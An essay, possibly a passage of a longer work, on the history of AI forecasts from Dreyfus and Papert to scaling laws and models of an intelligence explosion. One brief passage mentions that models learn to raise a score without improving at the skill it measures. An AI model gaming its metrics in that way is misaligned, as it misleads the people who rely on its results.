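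Dreyfus considered two explanations for the slow progress of the early 1960s. AI might be like an object approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last but is still possible. Or it might be like the climber at the top of the tree, who can't get any higher by climbing. Researchers would need more effort in the first case and a different method in the second. The two cases are hard to tell apart on a graph of progress, because a climber also slows down among the thin upper branches.

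In 2012 Dreyfus wrote that there had been a "discontinuity" in the supposed continuum of steady progress, and that the unexpected obstacle was common-sense knowledge. He meant a gap that stops steady work, whereas an optimist who expects a discontinuity means a leap across such a gap. Both can be right. Dreyfus himself pointed out in 1965 that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they abandoned alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus. A field that advances this way would stall for a long time and then might move quickly.

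Bar-Hillel argued that early success is weak evidence of later success, but a promising start can still lead to major advances. Mitchell lists several systems that people hailed as steps toward general AI, including Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue's methods led to better chess programs and not much else. But developers built GPT-3's successors with the same basic approach, plus far more training and reinforcement learning, and in 2026 one such model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Whether or not this approach leads to human-level AI, it has produced models far more capable than GPT-3. One difference between the two systems was already visible in 2020, since GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write stories, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

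### Too many possibilities

One reason that methods stopped working on harder problems was the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. A program that looks n moves ahead, counting both players' moves, therefore has to consider about

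35ⁿ

positions. That is 1,225 positions for two moves, 1.5 million for four and 1.8 billion for six. At ten moves it is nearly 3 quadrillion.

Easier games make it harder to see how quickly the number of positions grows as a program looks further ahead. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested 7 as a plausible average number of available moves per turn in checkers, which gives only about 118,000 positions six moves ahead. Chess has so many more moves per turn that a computer 1,000 times as fast lets a program look only about two moves further ahead. Somebody who had watched a computer play good checkers might have guessed that chess needed only a somewhat faster computer.

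The number of combinations also grows rapidly outside games. If each word in a 20-word sentence has three possible meanings, the sentence has about 3.5 billion combinations of meanings. In his 1973 report, Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on researchers' failure to recognise this kind of growth, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

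Dreyfus thought that people avoid the combinatorial explosion by using a different kind of thinking. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions when they analyse a move. Dreyfus quoted a chess player who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through particular moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Programs could count out but had no good way to zero in. They used rules of thumb to discard unpromising moves, and Dreyfus objected that such rules would either discard some good moves or leave too many to examine.

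Chess programs overcame this obstacle in two ways. The first was mostly computing power. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip moves that cannot affect its final choice. The number of positions to examine still grows exponentially, but more slowly, and computers kept getting exponentially faster. In 1997 Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second.

The second was learning. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves were worth examining, so it searched only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which it beat. AlphaZero's method closely resembles Dreyfus's account of zeroing in and counting out, although it ran on the kind of computer that he thought could not do this.

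### Common sense and toy worlds

Bar-Hillel's best-known example of the common-sense problem is a story about a boy who finds his toy box "in the pen". A reader knows at once that this means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. To translate the sentence, a program needs information about the rough sizes of these objects. It also needs a way to determine that size is relevant, which is harder.

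Dreyfus made the same point about betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, and one that works through a fixed list sometimes misses the fact that decides the race. The programmer can add rules about which facts are relevant, but then the program needs further rules about when those rules apply.

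From about 1965 to 1975, researchers at MIT tried to put the problem off by working in "microworlds", artificial settings with very few things in them. The most famous microworld program was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which obeyed typed commands about a simulated world of blocks. Winograd could list everything in that world and everything that could happen to it. The researchers hoped to make such worlds gradually more realistic and then combine them.

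Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that this failed because the toy worlds left out the background of shared concerns without which business and theatre, for instance, make no sense. Joining ten toy worlds produces a larger one that still lacks this background. The 1954 translation demonstration had a similar weakness, because its designers had chosen its 250 words and its sentences in advance. Winograd eventually lost faith in AI and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

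Other researchers tried to write the background knowledge down. According to the Dreyfus brothers, Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The brothers suspected that common sense isn't a collection of facts. A child who plays with liquids for several years learns what they do in many typical cases, but may never have anything like a theory of liquids.

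If so, neural networks had a better chance than hand-written rules, because they learn from examples. But the brothers doubted them too, and wrote that they might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail". Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network might pick one that no person would consider reasonable. The brothers thought a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to share people's sense of what is reasonable.

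As late as 2021, Mitchell wrote that nobody knew how to give machines this kind of knowledge. Language models have since acquired much of it. They interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly and can explain why the box isn't in a writing pen, though they still make strange mistakes. They learned from enormous numbers of examples rather than a list of facts, much as the Dreyfus brothers imagined a child learning about liquids, but without a body. People with bodies wrote the text they learned from, so bodies may still matter for where such knowledge comes from.

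### Skills that people don't notice

Early researchers also misjudged which tasks were difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had plenty of time to improve those skills, and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is very recent, so people are still bad at it. Their difficulty with it is weak evidence of how hard it is for a machine.

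This misled programmers because writing a program by hand requires knowing the steps, and people know the steps of long division much better than the steps of recognising a face. As Mitchell recounts, Simon thought that everything interesting in thought takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. He was setting aside recognition, one of the most difficult things the brain does. Minsky later remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

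The paradox describes the early decades well. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, well before they could reliably identify what was in a photograph. It has been a poor guide since then. Driverless cars were carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix, Arizona, by 2020, years before a machine helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Conversation, which Mitchell listed among the hardest challenges for machines, now looks easier than housework. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers thought worth working on, and that it cannot predict which will turn out to be hard.

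Learning probably explains much of the change. If a network can learn a skill from examples, nobody has to be able to describe the steps. The number of examples matters more. People have written vast amounts of text and taken billions of photographs, but they have recorded far less about how it feels to pick up a wet glass or fold a shirt.

Mitchell names four fallacies that lead people to expect AI too soon. They include the first-step fallacy and the assumption behind Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Another is that "intelligence is all in the brain", which implies that a large enough computer with the right software could be intelligent. As an example, she quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who thought that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections, and that hardware engineers would make such networks possible.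 Much larger networks did turn out to read much better, which supports Hinton's view. Mitchell's argument that thinking depends on the body has held up better for physical skills.

The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes is taking names too literally. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the names were accurate. He suggested calling the same code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood something. Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks. When machines beat human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" in the name, journalists reported that computers could read better than people. But a network can often get the right answers from a shortcut. For example, if most of the animal photographs in a collection have blurred backgrounds, a network can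 score well at finding animals by learning to detect blur.

Names mislead people less when the test is the job itself. Lean can check whether a proof is correct without anyone deciding whether Claude "understands" the zeta function. But most work has no such checker, and a good score on a test with an impressive name can still mislead people there.

### Driverless cars and the cost of reliability

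Building a product that works nearly every time can take far longer than building a demonstration that works once, in conditions that the demonstrator chooses. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. That percentage didn't measure how much of the steering problem had been solved, though it would have been natural to think that only 2 percent remained.

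Suppose a self-driving car handles 99 percent of situations correctly and its developers want to reach 99.9 percent. The score rises by less than one percentage point, but they have to remove nine tenths of the failures. The remaining failures also tend to be the hardest to remove, because developers deal with the common ones first. In a million miles of driving, a situation that comes up once every thousand miles appears about a thousand times, while one that comes up once every million miles may not appear at all.

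It also takes longer to check that the car has improved. If a car fails at random with probability p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure. A standard ten times as strict takes thirty million. Simulated driving helps because developers can create rare situations, but only those they have thought of.

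The effect on users is very different from the effect on the score. The table uses the simplifying assumptions that a trip contains 1,000 situations and that a single failure ruins it.

| Situations handled correctly | Failures per million situations | Trips without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 99% |

Each row is a tenfold improvement over the one before. A car in the first row almost never finishes a trip, but after two improvements it finishes nine out of ten. Even then, no company could run it without a driver. Steady technical progress can therefore mean a long wait and then a usable product that seems to arrive suddenly, as with aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that do long office or research tasks, where success rates are still uneven.

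Forecasters in the 2010s badly underestimated this work. Mitchell cites a 2015 *Guardian* headline predicting that readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and a 2016 *Business Insider* article predicting 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million cars with full self-driving software in a year. Apart from small services such as the one in Phoenix, almost none of this existed in 2020.

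By late 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary business in some American cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa download its app and hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

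The best figures come from California, where companies report their rides to the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The figures show that the service works on a large scale, but they don't measure its safety, and Waymo still operates only in areas it has chosen.

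The forecasts for 2020 were wrong about the date, and more wrong about how self-driving cars would arrive. Forecasters expected millions of private cars that could drive themselves anywhere, but the technology came as a taxi service that spreads from one city to the next. Dreyfus's picture of a gap doesn't fit driving very well either, since the cars improved gradually until companies could remove the driver.

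### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus's 1965 paper infuriated AI researchers. In the longest reply, an MIT memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) accused him of technical incompetence on almost every page, but he also usefully separated three claims Dreyfus was making: that there is a limit to what computers can do, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved.

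Dreyfus had argued that programs have a limit because a program betting on horse races will sometimes overlook the decisive fact and do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people have limits too, since other intelligent people will sometimes make the same mistake. Dreyfus had shown only that a machine cannot be infallible, which no one required.

Papert thought the supposed stagnation was a sign of maturity. The first aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners each solved a small technical problem. An outsider who judged these engineers by whether each had built a whole aeroplane would have concluded that aviation was in decline.

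His strongest objections were to how close Dreyfus thought the limit was. Whenever a particular program failed, he wrote, Dreyfus concluded that the whole problem was unsolvable. Dreyfus treated the difficulties Simon and Newell had reported with their own programs as obstacles for every possible program. He also wrote that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers and never asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better at tasks beyond the machines of the early 1960s.

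Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That was fair, but he had also used their weakness as evidence that the boundary was near, and that evidence was out of date in about two years.

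### Dreyfus's predictions in hindsight

Dreyfus was more specific than most critics, so his predictions can be checked. He expected digital computers to succeed at simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and at games like tic-tac-toe and checkers. He thought they would make only limited progress on chess and go. He expected no progress on natural translation, riddles or the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, which he said would require an entirely different sort of computer. Digital computers now do all of these things, most of them very well.

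He was much more accurate about the methods of his day. Nobody ever produced good translation or general common sense by writing rules, despite decades of effort. What worked was learning from examples, which spares the programmer from having to list the relevant facts. The new type of computer that Claude Shannon had called for in 1961 was similar: it would work with patterns and vague similarities, and its individual parts would have no simple, easily described function. (Shannon was less consistently cautious than his best-known remarks suggest. Mitchell quotes him in the same year as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.)

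Dreyfus limited his case to digital computers, so it is also unfair to remember him as thinking that no machine could be intelligent. The preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being.

Dreyfus mistakenly assumed that a machine that works in exact steps can deal only with exact, unambiguous facts. Papert had already pointed out that the letter x in an equation is a definite symbol even when the number it stands for is unknown. Neural networks are a practical example. Every step inside them is exact arithmetic, but the individual numbers need not stand for any definite fact about the world. A small network of Hinton's, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves described in their 1988 essay, could run on a digital computer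 even though most of its units did not correspond to any feature that a person could name.

Papert later made a mistake much like the one he had criticised. In 1969 he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book about the neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been building since the 1950s. They proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether a number of dots is odd or even, unless it was impractically large. The proofs were correct, but they also gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", meaning that adding more layers would not help much, although they called this an important question for research.

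Hardly anyone took up the question of whether networks with more layers could do better. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks. Papert had been right to tell Dreyfus that the failure of one algorithm doesn't make a problem unsolvable. Likewise, the failure of Rosenblatt's single layer didn't mean that all neural networks would fail. Today's language models have dozens of layers or more.

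## The diminishing-returns objection and its models

Like Dreyfus, who compared AI to an object approaching the speed of light, modern critics argue that progress gets harder as it continues. They say this will prevent an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement by improving AI research.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off such an explosion, as Stan reported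 in *The window for action may close* (2026).

Good's argument shows at most that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, then after 25 generations the latest machine is nearly 11 times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first.

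The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* turns this thesis into an equation whose solution is exponential growth. That is still weaker than what Good had in mind, because exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate. For the rate to rise, each generation has to bring a larger percentage gain or arrive sooner.

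In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise by asking what return an AI would get from investing its abilities in improving those same abilities. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was that slow only because a small share of them came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

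Yudkowsky used k to sort the positions in the debate, without claiming that minds behave like uranium. If k is below 1, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish little more than one copy, because the easy discoveries are gone. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and if it is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

He argued for high returns partly from history. People invented farming, science and computers, but they could not use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself. This is a good reason to expect AI to have a way of improving that people never had, but the returns could still be small, as the critics expect.

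### Why ideas may get harder to find

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected it by 2045 and thought the 21st century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the century's first years. Allen and Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" instead. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was the human brain, which they thought was getting harder to understand as scientists learned more about it.

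AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. On this argument, to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves, who did not call a singularity impossible but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

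The weak point is the assumption that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Nobody has copied a human brain this way, but Cannon was right that understanding was not essential. Developers train language models without knowing in any detail how the finished networks work, and neuroscience contributed little to the recent gains.

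*Lossy self-improvement* presents a newer version of the brake that avoids this problem and applies to AI development itself. Models are getting much better at each narrow task involved in building a leading model, but developers still have to combine those tasks into one very complicated system, and the complexity may cancel much of the benefit.

Economists have measured diminishing returns to research in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued from 1971 to 2014, but it took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

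This result is central to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), the most careful philosophical statement of the objection. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish that live in shallow water and bite at anything are caught first, leaving shrewder ones that stay deep. He reports that US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also reports that rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

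Thorstad also stresses that the fast growth would have to last a long time. Defenders of the hypothesis usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and growth that starts fast often levels off long before producing so large an increase. A 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. When that date passed last month, the population was a little over 8 billion. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who predicts an explosion needs very strong evidence that the growth will last.

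A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what would happen if designing machines had diminishing returns like those in chess. If an AI's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then its intelligence after time T is roughly proportional to T · log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

But the chess comparison depends heavily on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Chess programs have therefore improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and nothing about chess makes either one the true measure of playing strength.

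### Scaling laws as diminishing returns

The clearest diminishing returns in AI come from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the computing, data and parameters used in training. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights.) The error is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. For computing C, the formula is usually

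L = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

No amount of computing can bring the loss below L₀, since nobody can predict every next word. The loss above L₀ is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, estimated an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, ten times the computing cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

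That exponent is now out of date. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 when a developer balances the two, so ten times as much computing cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, and halving that loss takes about 90 times as much. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got an exponent of roughly 0.18, which means that halving the loss takes about 50 times as much computing.

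These numbers make the improvement look larger than it was. Kaplan's formula had no floor, so it treated all of the loss as reducible, while Hoffmann's had a floor of 1.69. For a model with a total loss of 2.0, only 0.31 is reducible under Hoffmann's formula. Cutting that 0.31 by 30 percent lowers the total by less than 5 percent. Returns diminish steeply under either formula, although OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than such formulas would suggest.

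Scaling laws have included diminishing returns from the start, so finding the returns they predict gives little reason for pessimism about AI. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests using the phrase "diminishing returns" only when results are worse than the known power laws predict.

### Why useful ability can still rise quickly

The loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of them are easy to predict or don't matter much. Suppose a 1,000-word solution to a problem contains ten decisive words, and a better model gives each of these words a probability of 90 percent instead of 10 percent. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the average over the whole text falls by only about 0.02, or about 1 percent if it started near 2. But the chance of getting all ten words right rises from one in 10 billion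 to 35 percent.

Developers have also been increasing their inputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three trends of the past decade in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms.

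*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes three years. With the old exponent of 0.05, the same increase lowers the loss by only 29 percent, but users noticed a great difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

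A model's abilities may improve faster or slower than its loss. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether new capabilities will grow exponentially or only linearly with time. Growth would be exponential if capabilities rise in proportion to effective compute, and linear if each further gain requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor. Scaling laws cannot settle this because they predict a model's loss, not what it can do at that loss.

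### A model of the feedback loop

So far, people have supplied the extra effort. An intelligence explosion would require AI to supply it, and to get better at research faster than the research gets harder. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher running on a fixed set of chips and writing one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

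Suppose each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the last. If two researchers need three months to write the first six papers, four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down, although the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, a first wait of two months is followed by waits of 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many such waits add up to only eight months. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress slows only when the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

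A general version uses S for the quality of the software and R for the research effort:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) · R^a

The left side is how fast the software improves. The exponent a says how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord traces this kind of equation to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage rate of growth:

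(dS/dt) / S = R^a / S^b

If R stays constant and b is above zero, growth slows as S rises. If R grows at a steady percentage rate, S can too, but only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when S grows a/b times as fast as R. The returns parameter, r = a/b, is therefore the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

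Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to S, and with suitable units

(dS/dt) / S = S^(a−b)

Growth accelerates if a is larger than b, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes b = 1 and a first doubling time of 12 months.

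| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17.0, 24.0, 33.9 | 75 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 30 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity in less than eight years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same division in a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, where a single parameter determines whether growth fades or becomes infinite in finite time. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but the software could improve enormously before then.

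The value of r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but not how long the first one takes. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. They also assume that ideas get harder to find faster than in the table, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Five doublings still take only about 300 days, and the software becomes about 30 times as good in its first year, although this counts as a "fizzle" by their definition.

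### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's work on image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Over that period, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to represent effort and got a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

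Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas also fall on both sides of 1. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with extra caution.

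They then adjust the figures. Training algorithms are only part of AI software, and better ways of using a finished model might raise r by up to a factor of two. Models also gain new abilities, which might double r again. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while computing was growing rapidly, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if software has to improve on its own, and that nobody can be confident either way.

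That last range covers nearly every position in the debate. In the table, ten doublings take more than 35 times as long at one end of it as at the other. The adjustments are also mostly judgement. Counting researchers ignores any change in their ability, and the best-documented estimate is for image recognition, not for the language models that would probably do the research.

Moore's law is Thorstad's leading example of diminishing returns, but its r is far above the threshold. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which puts r at about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though they think these may be somewhat too high. This doesn't mean that chips could start an explosion by themselves, since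 they also need factories that take years to build. But a measured fall in research productivity shows only that b is above zero, and an explosion is possible unless b is larger than a.

The same applies to a recent model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but the outcome still depends on the comparison with a.

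Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, goes further. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the strength of his loop is comparable to r, that implies a value between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Eth and Davidson's range. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

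As Smith explains, Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The first claim is mainly evidence about when the loop will close. R cannot rise in proportion to S while people still have to do some essential part of the work, so the loop isn't closed yet, but it may be strong once it is. The third claim has become harder to defend since September, because METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has found that research at Anthropic is speeding up.

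The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks recursive self-improvement will begin soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields where a computer can check the results, and that AI research is one of them. One obvious measure is pretraining loss. Others could be how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He expects models that are good at research to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

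Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing a measure is most of the difficulty, because models learn to raise a score without getting better at what it was supposed to measure. Patel replies that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also works for images. This is a fair answer for advances people have already recognised, but it is less reassuring about an automated researcher that tests thousands of ideas against one score. Even if Patel is right that AI can do the work, we learn more from that about how soon R will depend on S than about how fast ideas will run out.

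### Computing and training time as bottlenecks

AI researchers need computing to run experiments as well as ideas to test. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each has half as much computing to work with. A simple way to include this is to let research effort depend equally on the software S and the stock of computing C:

R = √(S · C)

With C fixed, R now rises only as the square root of S, which halves the effective value of r. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition becomes 0.7, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If extra researchers contribute nothing without more chips for experiments, the feedback loop is even weaker.

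Eth and Davidson answer that with better algorithms, experiments also need less computing. If a researcher can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. The same chips can then run S times as many experiments, so C in the equation becomes S · C, and R is again proportional to S. AI researchers could also remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

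This works only if small experiments are good substitutes for large ones. Some algorithms may show their advantages only in very large models, which will still need a lot of computing however efficient small ones become. Eth and Davidson acknowledge another possibility that would help the sceptics, which is that ideas might run out much faster than they did historically if the stock of chips were fixed. Each past increase in computing let researchers look for easy improvements at a size nobody had tried, but with a fixed stock they would have to keep searching the same ground. Eth and Davidson call it an open question how much past progress in software depended on growing hardware.

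Training time is another bottleneck, since a new model can't help design its successor until its training is finished. Developers could shorten the wait by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can train a model with ten times as much effective compute as the last one in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

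Ord shows that the delay nonetheless changes the mathematics. His key quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the individual gains are. Capability can become infinite only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

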